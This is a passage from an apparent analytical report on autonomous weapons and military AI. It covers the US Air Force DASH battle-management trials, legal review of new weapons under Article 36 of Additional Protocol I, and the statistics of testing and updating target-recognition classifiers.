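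Doctrine also covers what the lieutenant should do when circumstances change. The lieutenant can't ask for instructions, so must decide whether to switch the weapons off, knowing that enemy tanks may be close behind the brigade. The weapons will keep applying the midnight decision until 6 a.m. unless someone stops them, which nobody can do if the jamming has also cut the platoon's own link to them. The commander could have prevented this by giving the platoon a cable to the weapons, or by setting a one-hour limit for the lieutenant to renew. With the shorter limit, however, a platoon under fire might miss a renewal and leave the bridge undefended.

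The platoon may also have semi-autonomous drones. If jamming breaks the link in flight, the lieutenant may want to let a drone search for a new target, which would make it an autonomous weapon. The duty to show initiative doesn't settle whether the lieutenant may do that. US Army commanders can reserve some decisions for themselves, and the brigade commander may also lack the authority to allow it. The brigade should settle this in its orders before midnight.

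If the platoon fires on the tractors, the lieutenant can explain the decision, and a court can punish any crime. If the weapons fire, their logs may be more accurate than a tired lieutenant's memory, but no subordinate made the choice, and a court cannot punish the weapons. The brigade commander remains responsible in both cases. When the weapons fire, the commander's legal position depends partly on what he or she could have known when activating them.

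The difference grows with the number of crossings. Suppose 20 lieutenants each guard a bridge, and each has a 5% chance of mistaking a tractor for an armoured vehicle. If their mistakes are independent, the expected number of errors is one, and the chance that all 20 err is practically zero. Now suppose identical software guards all 20 bridges, with a 5% chance that some condition, such as a new kind of trailer, causes the same error everywhere. The expected number of errors is still one, but there is a 5% chance that all 20 sites fail together.

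In practice, lieutenants aren't fully independent, because they learn from the same manuals, and the weapons would face somewhat different conditions at each bridge. One update can also correct every copy of the software, whereas an army has to retrain its lieutenants in groups. But the update helps only after someone has noticed the fault, and an enemy who notices it first can exploit it at every bridge.

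### Machines that draft plans

The most detailed public evidence on machine planning comes from a series of US Air Force trials in Las Vegas, the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software developers spend two weeks alongside battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the prototype decision tools used when the series began in April 2025.

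The DASH 2 experiment, held in the summer of 2025, was about choosing the best available weapon for an identified target. Six companies and one military team watched crews do this unaided and then built tools to help them. In the final demonstrations, crews with the tools competed against crews without them. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that machines made recommendations in under ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as people working alone, with about the same accuracy. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said the machines took about eight seconds and produced ten plans, while people took about 16 minutes and produced three. Neither account explains why the first ratio of machine to human options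 is about nine times the second.

Claude added that some of the machine's plans were unworkable, and described software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor despite cloudy weather. Someone has to catch such errors, which is hard when there are so many plans. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need five hours for a single problem. In practice, officers would read only the plans that the software ranked highest.

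In DASH 3, held in September 2025, people and machines drew up whole courses of action, such as how to re-base aircraft after an attack on their airfield or protect a drifting warship. Seven teams took part, with American, Canadian and British operators. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official account by Henley, reports that the machines needed less than a minute and people about 19 minutes. The Air Force judged 97% of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, against 48% of the human plans, but it has not named the graders.

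Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. Most knew air operations best, and all had to work with unclassified approximations of their usual data. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the people forgot parts of it. The developers of the winning tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the text so that their software could use them.

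The 97% is also the best tool's score, while the 48% covers all the human plans, and the Air Force has not published the other tools' scores. The result shows that a well-prepared program can beat stressed staff on unfamiliar problems, which is important because both stress and unfamiliar problems are common in war. It is weaker evidence of how an average tool would compare with an experienced staff using its own data. Drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that units can execute, and Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

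In May 2026 the Air Force linked the steps in a larger trial called MASH. One tool recommended actions against a target, another ranked the means of carrying them out, and a third added the supporting forces. Captain Adam Sochia told Henley that a week earlier a task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool they could finish five or six in that time. The team had also had a week of practice, so the software may not explain all of the improvement. Operators evaluated the tools while the developers sat behind them making changes, which helps improve software but makes its performance hard to measure reliably. The official account does not state what share of the plans were workable.

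These trials bear more on central planning than on the lieutenant at the bridge. The published results don't cover a small unit cut off from its network, or a plan carried out against an enemy who adapts to it. They also don't show how often crews caught a bad recommendation. One officer who took part in DASH 3 said her trust grew as she used the tools, but controlled studies of trust in machine advice are better evidence.

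The most recent DASH, in July 2026, again asked teams to automate recommended actions and courses of action, according to Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. Henley reports that a member of the Space Force led the crew and that the organizers changed the rules of engagement during the scenario. The Air Force measured runs with and without the companies' tools but has not published speeds or scores. Ohlund says the trials are moving towards ambiguous problems in which operators must weigh trade-offs and "there is no perfect answer". Graders will find it harder to agree on which plan makes the right trade-off than to check whether a missile has the range to reach its target, so the share of viable plans will become a less useful measure of machine planning.

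## How a weapon is legally reviewed

A lieutenant guarding a bridge cannot test on the spot whether an autonomous weapon can tell a tank from a tractor, so somebody should do that long before. A lawyer should also ask beforehand whether the force may use the weapon for such a task at all. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I of 1977 requires this legal review. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether its use would, "in some or all circumstances", break any international rule that binds the state.

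Some of the states that negotiated the protocol wanted an international body to judge new weapons, but the idea won little support, according to *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), a post from the Lieber Institute at West Point. Each state therefore reviews its own weapons. Article 36 is a single sentence that doesn't define its terms or set out a procedure. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006), written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), proposes a review procedure based on the article's text and the practice of the few states that had disclosed how they review weapons.

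### Which states must review

More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The rest have the same duty only if it is also customary international law, meaning a rule that binds states because they generally follow it and believe they must. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, explains that this is hard to establish because, when nearly every state belongs to a treaty, an observer can't easily tell whether states are following custom or the treaty.

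Courts have sometimes inferred a customary rule from a treaty's very wide membership, and the inference is stronger if successive treaties contain the same rule. Buchan counts the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 as an earlier example. It is a weak precedent because, in the passage that Lawand quotes, the parties only reserved the right to reach an understanding about future improvements in weapons and didn't promise to review their own.

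The behaviour of states outside the protocol also counts against a customary duty to review weapons. The US policy of reviewing weapons is three years older than the protocol, and American lawyers had judged individual weapons much earlier. During the First World War the Army's chief legal office found a new armour-piercing bullet lawful, although pilots hesitated to carry it for fear of how the Germans would treat them if they were captured. Yet the US government says it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel, also outside the protocol, calls legal review "the best instrument" for making sure that a state uses only lawful weapons, but does not call it an obligation.

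The ICRC instead derives the duty from the Geneva Conventions, which oblige every state to respect the law of war and ensure respect for it. A state can hardly do that if it issues weapons nobody has checked. Buchan accepts this argument but thinks it requires states only to check a weapon against the law of war before fielding it. Only Article 36 requires them to start the review while they are still studying the weapon, and to apply the rest of international law as well. That seems right, because a general duty to obey the law of war doesn't specify when in procurement a review must start.

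Many states that are clearly bound don't seem to comply. The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* reported in July 2019 that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons, and Buchan still relied on that count in 2026. Even if all of them belonged to the protocol, they would be at most about one in nine of its members. The true number may be higher, since a state can review weapons without telling anyone. But the Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024), which draws on ten years of government submissions to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, also describes reviews as "far from universal".

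### What starts a review

The duty to review covers means of warfare as well as weapons. A means of warfare can be equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's capacity to attack. The Netherlands and Switzerland hold that a reviewer must consider a targeting sensor if it is a critical part of a missile system. Buchan would treat the whole of Israel's Iron Dome as one weapon system, because it identifies and intercepts incoming rockets in one continuous process. US policy requires reviews only of weapons and weapon systems, so American lawyers have to be more careful about where a system ends. It is harder to decide whether the duty covers software that only recommends targets.

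A weapon is "new" if it is new to the state, even if other armies have used it for decades. On an ICRC blog, a Belgian officer explained that his country reviews every weapon not yet in its arsenal, as well as existing weapons whose function changes, for example when someone adds an accessory. Buchan's test is whether the change is material. If engineers make a drone lighter to save fuel, the old review still applies. If they modify software that defends a state's own networks so that it can pursue attackers into the attackers' networks, the state needs a new review. Joining a new treaty can also require a new review of weapons already in service. Retraining and software updates make it much harder to judge whether a change is material.

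A review should start early and continue in stages. It can be brief at the study stage and becomes more thorough as prototypes and test results appear. Lawand advises completing it before the state signs a production or purchase contract, partly because a ministry that waits may pay for years of work on a weapon it can't use. Buyers have to conduct their own review rather than rely on the seller's opinion or another government's. A manufacturer may exaggerate a weapon's accuracy, and the buyer may plan to use it in a way the manufacturer never considered.

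Companies complicate this timetable because the duty to review weapons falls on states. In *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, Sari and Evans (2026) warn that much of Britain's military AI now starts with companies, which may finish a product before any government lawyer sees it. The defence ministry could then have to choose between an expensive redesign and the risk of breaking the law. The ministry's main rulebook on military AI devotes almost 50 paragraphs to ethical questions and three to legal ones, so it would give little help to a company that wanted to design a product with the review in mind.

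### Reviewers and their evidence

Lawand found that Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden used committees to review weapons, while Australia and the United States gave the task to a single official who consulted experts. She reads Article 36 as requiring at least a standing procedure. Buchan disagrees and would accept a temporary committee, or even a field commander with a legal adviser. But he doubts that a commander could review a complex AI system this way, because the engineers who understand it are unlikely to be at the front.

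The reviewer needs to know what the weapon is for, how accurate and reliable it is, how large an area it affects, and whether its effects can be limited in time and space. The reviewer also needs medical evidence on the wounds it causes and how many victims are likely to die, and environmental evidence on the damage and how long it would last. The U.S. Department of Defense (2017), replying to a questionnaire from a Swedish research institute, listed what its Navy lawyers receive: a list of the weapon's parts, how it is meant to be used, test data, its effects on people and objects, and a comparison with the accuracy of similar weapons that have already passed review.

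A weapon that recognizes targets by machine learning can produce excellent test results that nobody can explain. Buchan warns that its compliance with the law may then be "more luck than judgement", because the reviewer can't tell whether the software has learned what a tank looks like or something else that appeared with tanks in the test pictures. An enemy may also cause misidentification, for instance by altering a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military transport. Buchan puts the burden on the technical experts to satisfy the reviewer, who should severely restrict or reject the weapon if they can't. Some of the best evidence may belong to the manufacturer, and the Lieber Institute found that contracts and trade secrets can prevent the state from obtaining it.

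### From the rules to a decision

The reviewer first checks whether a treaty or customary law bans this kind of weapon, as with poison, chemical weapons and lasers designed to blind. If no such ban applies, the reviewer applies the general rules, which prohibit weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, that cannot be directed at a specific military target, or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. US lawyers ask much the same questions, then look for any restrictions specific to that type of weapon.

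States and scholars disagree about how much more a review should cover. Buchan would include human rights law, which the Department of Defense generally leaves out. Lawand would also have reviewers consider the "Martens clause", under which people remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule covers them. If the clause is an independent test, a reviewer could reject a weapon because it selects human targets by itself, however accurate it is. Buchan thinks state practice doesn't support that reading and treats the clause as an aid to interpreting other rules. The United States also denies that the clause has independent legal effect.

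A reviewer can't fully apply the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions before there is an attack to judge, but can ask whether a commander will be able to comply with them when using the weapon in foreseeable situations.

The reviewer may approve the weapon, approve it with limits on its use, ask for design changes first, or find it unlawful. Lawand argues that a finding of illegality must stop the purchase as a matter of law, and the Lieber Institute agrees that it should override any advice in favour of using the weapon. A favourable finding doesn't oblige anyone to buy the weapon.

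### Expected use

States have to assess only a weapon's "normal or expected use", not every possible misuse. As the ICRC's commentary on the protocol points out, soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. The reviewer may also approve only part of the expected use. Buchan gives the example of an autonomous weapon that sets things on fire. The reviewer could approve its use against unoccupied buildings and vehicles, but should forbid its use against people because of the suffering it would cause.

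A reviewer can learn from doctrine and procedures how a familiar kind of weapon is likely to be used, but a new kind may not have any yet. American joint doctrine writers work from existing equipment, while Lawand wants reviews to begin when a weapon is still a design. The reviewer therefore depends on a concept of employment, a document in which the developers or future users describe how they plan to use the weapon. This document is a forecast, usually written by people who want the weapon approved.

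The forecast of how a weapon will be used can be wrong even if everyone is honest. Units may find that a drone bought for reconnaissance in the mountains works well enough over a suburb, and start using it there without instructions in any manual. Once headquarters knows that crews do this routinely, it can't plausibly call the practice misuse. Lawand recommends a new review whenever evidence emerges about a weapon's performance or effects, including after it has entered service.

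When a weapon uses AI, its expected use includes the people and data around it. The Lieber Institute's *New Technologies, Armed Conflict, and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) advises reviewers to assess an algorithm together with the data it uses, how operators interact with it, the conditions in which it was tested, the ways it is likely to fail and how an enemy might deceive it.

### A loitering munition in the desert and in a town

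An army might want to buy a loitering munition with an image classifier, software that labels the objects a camera sees. After launch, the munition circles over an area the operator has set and dives on any vehicle it labels as armour. No ban on a specific type of weapon covers it, and its small explosive warhead causes familiar wounds. The review therefore depends mainly on whether the army can direct the munition at military targets and limit the harm to civilians.

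The concept of employment describes attacks on tank units in open desert. In tests there, the classifier labels 95% of armoured vehicles correctly and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for armour. The army expects about 20 armoured vehicles and 10 civilian ones in a typical search area. Two years later, it wants to use the same munition in a town with 5 armoured vehicles and 2,000 civilian ones. The table assumes that the classifier is just as accurate in the town and that the army launches enough munitions to attack everything labelled as armour.

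| | Open desert | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicles present | 20 | 5 |
| Civilian vehicles present | 10 | 2,000 |
| Armoured vehicles attacked (95%) | 19 | 4.75 |
| Civilian vehicles attacked (1%) | 0.1 | 20 |
| Share of attacks that hit civilian vehicles | About 0.5% | About 81% |

In the town, the same munition would hit civilian vehicles in about four out of five attacks. No treaty sets a maximum error rate, so the reviewer has to use judgement, but could hardly find that a weapon that hits civilian vehicles this often can be directed at military targets in a town.

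The real figures would probably be worse because, as Sari and Evans point out, AI systems become unreliable when an army uses them outside their intended environment. A classifier trained on desert pictures may struggle with shadows, parked lorries and vehicles half hidden by walls. Sari and Evans distinguish the factual finding that an object is a certain kind of vehicle from the legal finding that it is a military objective, so even a correct label doesn't settle the legal question. For example, the classifier could correctly label an old tank in the town square as armour even though it is a monument. The classifier also doesn't count the people standing near a tank, so the commander would need another way to estimate the harm to them before launching.

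Over 100 searches in the desert, the army would expect to destroy 1,900 armoured vehicles and 10 civilian ones. A reviewer could reasonably approve this use with conditions. Crews might have to keep the search area away from roads and settlements, launch only in the light and weather covered by the tests, check for civilian traffic shortly before launch, and keep the search short so that the check remains valid.

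The reviewer should refuse to approve autonomous attacks in the town. The army could instead propose that an operator select each target from live video, which would make the munition semi-autonomous. That would be a different expected use and would need its own evidence. Testers would have to find out whether the video link works between tall buildings and whether operators have enough time and see enough detail to notice a mistake.

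### Getting the conditions to the commander

The reviewer's desert conditions protect people only if the crew knows about them. Lawand wants states to put such limits into the weapon's rules of engagement or operating procedures. Doctrine and training can then explain the reasons for them. A reviewer can also ask for a technical limit, such as software that stops the munition from attacking outside a programmed area. This protects against a crew that forgets the limits, but not against one that enters the wrong coordinates.

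The American system makes this transfer less certain. The Department of Defense says that a reviewing lawyer, acting alone, generally can't impose conditions on a weapon's use. The lawyer can advise that the force needs training, doctrine or rules of engagement, which other offices write. Because these texts often apply to a whole class of weapons, a rule for all loitering munitions might easily omit a warning that one model's classifier has passed tests only in the desert.

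Buchan thinks a review should do more than approve or reject a weapon. He calls it a "dyadic process", meaning an exchange between the reviewer and the commander. The reviewer has months to study test results and the law but can't see the future battlefield. The commander can, but has no time to study the weapon, so a good review passes on what the reviewer has learned.

His example is an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun. It tells soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but much less well at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer would give commanders a checklist so that they deploy the vehicle only in conditions where it can make the distinction. Australian reviewers can already find a weapon "generally lawful" subject to listed considerations about its use. Participants at a 2023 expert meeting in Sydney also wanted users and their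 legal advisers to know the conditions for which a reviewer had approved an autonomous weapon.

Buchan's proposal addresses a real weakness, because a commander learns almost nothing from a bare approval. But a reviewer under pressure to approve a doubtful weapon could attach a long list of warnings and leave the commander to sort out the problem in combat. A condition is useful only if the commander can tell whether it is met, which is possible for "use only in clear weather" but not for "use only where the classifier is reliable".

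Units should in turn report failures to reviewers, so that reviewers can reconsider their approval. Governments would have to decide where such a review ends and ordinary legal advice on an operation begins. US Air Force instructions from 2011 strictly separated the two and left legal questions about how a weapon is used to the unit using it. That division makes sense for a rifle, which behaves much the same everywhere, but less sense for a classifier whose error rate depends on where the unit uses it.

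### When doctrine changes

Article 36 covers methods of warfare as well as weapons. Buchan defines a method as the "structural" way a force uses a weapon, such as high-altitude bombing or attack by swarms of AI-enabled drones. The tactics, techniques and procedures of individual units are not methods, so a platoon can change the order in which it launches its drones without an Article 36 review.

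Lawand seems to disagree, because she includes tactics and operating procedures in the scope of a review. The two views are compatible if tactics serve as evidence of a weapon's expected use. A lawyer reviewing the weapon would then have to know the tactics but would not have to review them separately. The Department of Defense has no specific requirement to review methods of warfare or doctrine, but its lawyers often consider a new method proposed for a weapon under review, and they may advise the people who write doctrine.

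Article 36 therefore requires a review of some changes in doctrine but not others. A review is required if a new manual replaces single drones sent against chosen targets with swarms released over a whole district, because that is a new method, but not if the manual only changes how crews share frequencies.

The move from desert to town is harder to classify because the army is still using single munitions against armour and could argue that the method is the same. But the earlier review covered only the desert, so its approval doesn't extend to towns. Britain's stated policy requires further review after any change in a system's "use or capability". Checking the manual's wording wouldn't be enough, because a lawyer might see nothing wrong with a sentence that permits loitering munitions in towns but omits the classifier's error rate.

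Image classifiers also weaken the distinction between methods and tactics. Suppose crews start flying the munition 500 metres higher to avoid gunfire. This is a tactic, but every vehicle now appears smaller in the image, so the test results may no longer apply. The Lieber Institute recommends clear triggers for reassessment. To set these triggers, each approval could list the assumptions behind it, such as terrain, height and weather. Anyone who changed a manual or procedure could then check whether the change affected any of those assumptions.

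### Secrecy and shared practice

Outsiders rarely see a completed review. The Department of Defense generally keeps its reviews private because they contain confidential legal advice and may include trade secrets or classified information. Lawand reported in 2006 that most American reviews were unclassified and that the public could request them under freedom of information law. Protocol members should share their review procedures with one another, but they don't have to disclose their findings.

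This makes it difficult to know how rigorous reviews are, or whether some states conduct them at all. France has proposed that states exchange information on their procedures and define best practices together. The Sydney meeting in 2023 produced 30 elements of possible good practice. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) reports that government experts presented their national practices at a third meeting, in Geneva in March 2025. These exchanges can help a state with no procedure to set one up, but they don't show how often reviewers have refused a weapon, or whether crews received the conditions attached to approved weapons.

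## Reviewing weapons whose software learns or is updated

A legal review relies on the weapon in service behaving like the one that testers examined. But a weapon that recognizes targets by machine learning may behave differently after a software update, in unfamiliar terrain, or when an enemy tries to fool it. The old test results may no longer apply, and a force at war may not have time to collect new ones.

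### Why learned software strains a review

Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions, which a reviewer's technical adviser can read. Developers instead train an image classifier on many labelled pictures, using a program that adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, or weights, until its labels mostly match the correct ones. A large model has millions or billions of weights, and nobody can find a rule for recognizing tanks by reading them, so the reviewer has to rely heavily on test results.

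Those results depend on the data. Buchan warns that developers may train a system on incomplete, biased or synthetic (computer-generated) data, which makes the system less predictable in new surroundings. Armies are likely to have this problem because in peacetime they can photograph their own tanks from every angle but have fewer pictures of an enemy's tanks, and fewer still of burnt or half-buried ones.

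Recent data from the war can fill such gaps, which is a good reason to retrain a classifier often. But Wood and Hamilton point out that even small changes to the data or the training process can change a model's behaviour in significant ways that are hard to trace. An engineer can usually say which other parts of a drone a new motor affects, but retraining may change every weight in a classifier at once. For example, extra pictures of snow-covered tanks could make the classifier better at finding them but worse at telling them from snow-covered buses.

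The simpler case is software that stops learning before the force deploys it, so every copy stays the same until the next update. Other software could keep learning in use. An autonomous gun might learn from its misses how far ahead of a moving vehicle to aim, but the same process might lead it to fire at longer range, where it recognizes vehicles less well. Each gun would also learn from its own experience, so an army with 500 guns could end up with 500 slightly different weapons. Lundgren and Wood think that systems which learn in real time almost certainly can't go through the testing and verification that a force needs before fielding them. A reviewer could approve such a system only by judging everything it might learn before the next review, so its designers would have to limit its learning tightly.

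Besides disguising objects, an enemy could hack into a system during development or after deployment and reprogram it to attack civilians. Buchan suggests that if technical experts can't settle such doubts, the reviewer might allow the weapon only for defence, in stable and predictable surroundings, or under direct human control throughout.

### How many trials are enough

Testers can't show that a classifier never makes a mistake, but they can show that its mistakes are probably rarer than some limit. Suppose they show it *n* civilian vehicles, picked independently from the kinds it will meet, and it mistakes none of them for armour. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out any error rate that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest rate they can't rule out is the 95% upper bound, which solves the equation

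(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

When *p* is small, it is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table gives the exact number of clean trials for several limits, and the time they would take on a range at 100 trials a day.

| To show an error rate below | Clean trials needed | Time at 100 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | Under a day |
| 1% | 299 | 3 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 30 days |
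| 0.01% | 29,956 | 300 days |

These numbers apply only if the classifier makes no mistakes. If it makes one, testers need 473 trials instead of 299 to show an error rate below 1%. A classifier with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 299 trials without a mistake only about 22% of the time, so a test of the minimum length would usually fail a weapon that meets the standard.

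The limit on the error rate should depend on the weapon's expected use. At a 1% error rate, the loitering munition described earlier would attack 20 civilian vehicles in each search of the town. At 0.1%, it would still attack two, along with about five armoured vehicles. A rate of 0.01% would reduce the civilian toll to one vehicle in every five searches, but demonstrating that rate takes almost 30,000 trials without an error.

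The formula works only if the trials are independent. Three thousand video frames of 30 vehicles don't count as 3,000 trials, because a classifier that mislabels a bus in one frame will probably mislabel it in the next. If it treats all the frames of a vehicle alike, testers have only 30 trials, and the upper bound is 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

An average failure rate can also hide a weakness in particular conditions. Suppose testers spread 300 clean trials evenly over 12 combinations of terrain, light and weather. Each combination gets 25 trials, so the upper bound on its failure rate is about 11%. To show a rate below 1% in every combination, they would need 3,588 clean trials in total. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* criticizes arguments that treat reliability as a simple measure that is straightforward to derive, and these examples support the criticism.

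### What carries over to a new theatre or a new version

Test results apply only to vehicles and surroundings like those in the test. Suppose testers have shown an error rate below 1%, and the army then moves to a theatre where 20% of the civilian vehicles are of types the test didn't include. In the worst case, the classifier gets them all wrong, and its error rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100%, or 20.8%. The true figure would probably be much lower, but the army can't know that without more trials. If testers can identify the new types, and nothing else has changed, they can limit the new trials to those types.

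Test results from before retraining belong to a different version of the software, even if the surroundings are the same. Strictly speaking, the count of trials without a failure therefore restarts at zero. Testers recover part of the lost evidence through regression tests, in which they run the new version on recordings of the old trials. This may take only minutes and shows whether the new version fails on cases that the old one handled correctly.

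Comparing the two versions directly can save more work. The new version can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two disagree, so its error rate is at most the old error rate plus the rate of disagreement. Testers can measure disagreement on unlabelled recordings, which are much cheaper to collect. Suppose the upper bound on the old version's error rate is 0.1%, and the two versions agree on all of 3,000 new, independent recordings of the expected surroundings. Testers can then have at least 90% confidence that the new version's error rate is below about 0.2%. The confidence is 90% because the figure combines two 95% bounds, either of which could be wrong.

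Regression tests on old recordings can't include a decoy the enemy invented last week or show how the munition flies, so some live trials remain necessary. Developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes the same recordings may also produce one that does well only on those recordings. New trials for each version reduce this problem but don't remove it. If a company submits 20 versions that each have a true error rate of 1%, and testers give each version 299 new trials, the chance that at least one version passes is about 64%. The reviewer should therefore ask how many earlier versions failed.

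The formula doesn't work for deliberate deception. Testers can sample ordinary vehicles at random, but an enemy who finds a disguise that works will put it on every vehicle. Testers can't use error-free trials without the disguise, however many they run, to set an upper limit on the error rate with it.

Testing on this scale is expensive. Boulanin, in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, saw the expense as a strong incentive for states to cooperate and share information. Sharing recordings could save smaller states a lot of work, but it would also give an enemy more opportunities to steal them and look for weaknesses.

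### When an updated weapon is new again

Buchan argues that states must review an AI weapon again only after a material change, so they don't have to review it continuously throughout its life. The wording of Article 36 supports this conclusion, since it covers a weapon up to its adoption but doesn't mention its use.

Australia takes a broader approach. Its 2024 review guide, which Buchan quotes, extends the review of autonomous weapons "across the AWS lifecycle", including their time in service. Buchan says the legal scholars Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders, among others, share this view. In the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024), Copeland, a colonel in the Australian Defence Force, describes three stages of review. Lawyers first tell the designers what the law requires. They then decide, before the weapon is used in an armed conflict, whether it is lawful.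 Once it is in use, they monitor whether it remains lawful.

In *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), Sanders and Copeland complained that reviewers had no standard methods. Copeland now proposes one, a "functional review" of software that performs tasks governed by the law of targeting, such as telling soldiers from civilians. Reviewers identify the rules for each task and the standard the software must meet. They then test the software in realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactics, and decide how much human control the task requires. In March 2024, Australia planned to try this method over the next 12 to 24 months.

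The two approaches overlap more than one might expect from the argument between them. An internal Australian Department of Defence rule requires a legal review before a "new or materially modified" weapon enters service, which is close to Buchan's test. Three possible updates to the loitering munition show where the two approaches still differ.

| Update | Material-change test | Lifecycle review |
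|---|---|---|
| Lighter airframe | No new review | Engineers check whether the camera still gets the same view, and lawyers act only if it doesn't |
| Lorries added to the target list | New review | New review |
| Classifier retrained on recent pictures of tanks | Depends on whether its behaviour has changed materially | Reviewers see test results for the new version |

Buchan is right that a lighter airframe needs no review, as long as the classifier receives the same kind of picture as before. A lighter drone might shake more in the wind and blur the image. Engineers could check for this quickly with a few test flights, but the material-change test doesn't require them to.

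Adding lorries is a clear case because it changes what the munition attacks. Many civilians drive lorries and hardly any drive tanks, so the old evidence about mistakes is of little use.

The hardest case is a retrained classifier. The munition's purpose, target list and warhead stay the same, so nothing material appears to have changed, but different software now chooses the targets. Somebody has to test the new version before a lawyer can say whether the change is material, and that testing already covers much of the technical work of a review. If the weapon keeps learning in use, its software changes without an update that would prompt anyone to ask whether the change is material.

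Lifecycle review deals with this better, but it takes a lot of work. A force with 50 kinds of weapon, each updated monthly, would have 600 updates a year, and lawyers who had to look at all of them might start approving them out of habit. A more workable arrangement would have engineers test every update and send the lawyers only those that might change what the weapon attacks or how often it makes mistakes. This would satisfy Buchan's test and provide most of the monitoring that Copeland wants.

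### Changes made near the front

At a symposium in May 2025, lawyers and technical experts discussed how an enemy might put tyres on tanks to stop autonomous weapons from recognizing them. Two US Army officers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describe this scenario in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. They think forces may sometimes need to update such weapons within hours, and an enemy can change the disguise again just as quickly.

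The tyres mainly endanger the troops who rely on the weapons, because the weapons fail to recognize the tanks. The update may be more dangerous for civilians, because a classifier retrained to recognize tanks covered in tyres might also start to label a farm trailer loaded with tyres as a tank. Testers wouldn't notice this if they checked only whether the new version found the disguised tanks. To rule out a 1% error rate for such trailers, they would need 299 trials without an error. That would take three days on the range described above, but the troops want the update tonight.

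Soldiers also change the hardware. In the Lieber Institute's *Unleashing Drone Dominance* (2025), Michael Meier, a law-of-war specialist, describes how Ukrainian soldiers adapt drones to drop hand grenades and fit them with anti-tank weapons or thermobaric charges, which kill by blast and heat. A drone that passed review with one warhead may cause quite different wounds with another. In July 2025, the Pentagon announced an effort to get small drones to its units faster. Meier warns that if lower-level units decide which drones to buy, some may reach the battlefield without a legal review.

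US Army rules already cover some of these changes. When soldiers modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or expected effects, the original legal opinion lapses and the Army's National Security Law Division must review the weapon again. McKee and Colclough call this centralized process a "single point of failure". They also want the Army to decide when retraining a weapon on an enemy's new tactics requires a new review. The current wording is open to dispute because the retrained weapon has the same intended use and the change in its effects may be apparent only after testing.

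### Approving a range of changes in advance

Among other measures, McKee and Colclough propose a general review of a base system, after which commanders and lawyers in the theatre would review modifications to it. A reviewer could also set limits within which developers may update the weapon without seeking approval again. For the loitering munition, the reviewer might allow retraining on new pictures of armoured vehicles if the target list and the search area stay the same and the new version passes the regression tests. Any other change would go back to the reviewer.

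Most of the work then happens before the war, when there is time for it. The first review takes longer and costs more, because testers have to examine a range of possible versions. Reviewers also have to guess which changes the force will need, and the enemy may choose a disguise the reviewers didn't think of. The tyre update might well fall outside the limits, since it needs new trials with civilian vehicles that carry tyres.

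Small changes can also add up. If each version may differ from the last on 0.5% of the recordings, ten updates could produce a difference of up to 5%. Testers can prevent this by comparing each version with the one the reviewer originally approved.

Somebody must also make sure crews are using an approved version. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a registry that ties every AI system to an identified legal person and lets people revoke the system's authority to act. For weapons, such a registry could record the approved version and block any other. But a unit cut off by jamming might not be able to consult it, and a mistaken block could disable weapons during a fight.

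### Moving the reviewers closer to the front

Meier wants the Pentagon to delegate reviews to military lawyers at the tactical and operational levels. The office that now conducts the reviews would help keep the results consistent. He would consider a new review only for significant changes. McKee and Colclough would let a unit's lawyer make a preliminary review and send it up the legal chain for final approval as the weapon matures. Lower levels would have more authority during combat operations. They also suggest a central board that could fast-track urgent cases, with AI software helping to sort them.

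Delegation would shorten the wait for a legal opinion, but a brigade's lawyer would still need evidence. Buchan's doubt about reviews by field commanders applies here too, because the brigade probably has no engineers who understand the software, no test range and no stock of trailers loaded with tyres. A secure link to the developers could help while communications last. The lawyer also advises the commander who wants the update, which makes the update harder to refuse. Two brigades might also reach opposite conclusions about the same software.

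A preliminary review is also risky if troops may use the weapon before the final decision, because a later refusal can't undo attacks already carried out. The fast-track board avoids this risk and keeps the expertise in one place, but every urgent case would still depend on one office. If the sorting software gave a dangerous update low priority, the board might not review it in time.

### Putting lawyers inside companies

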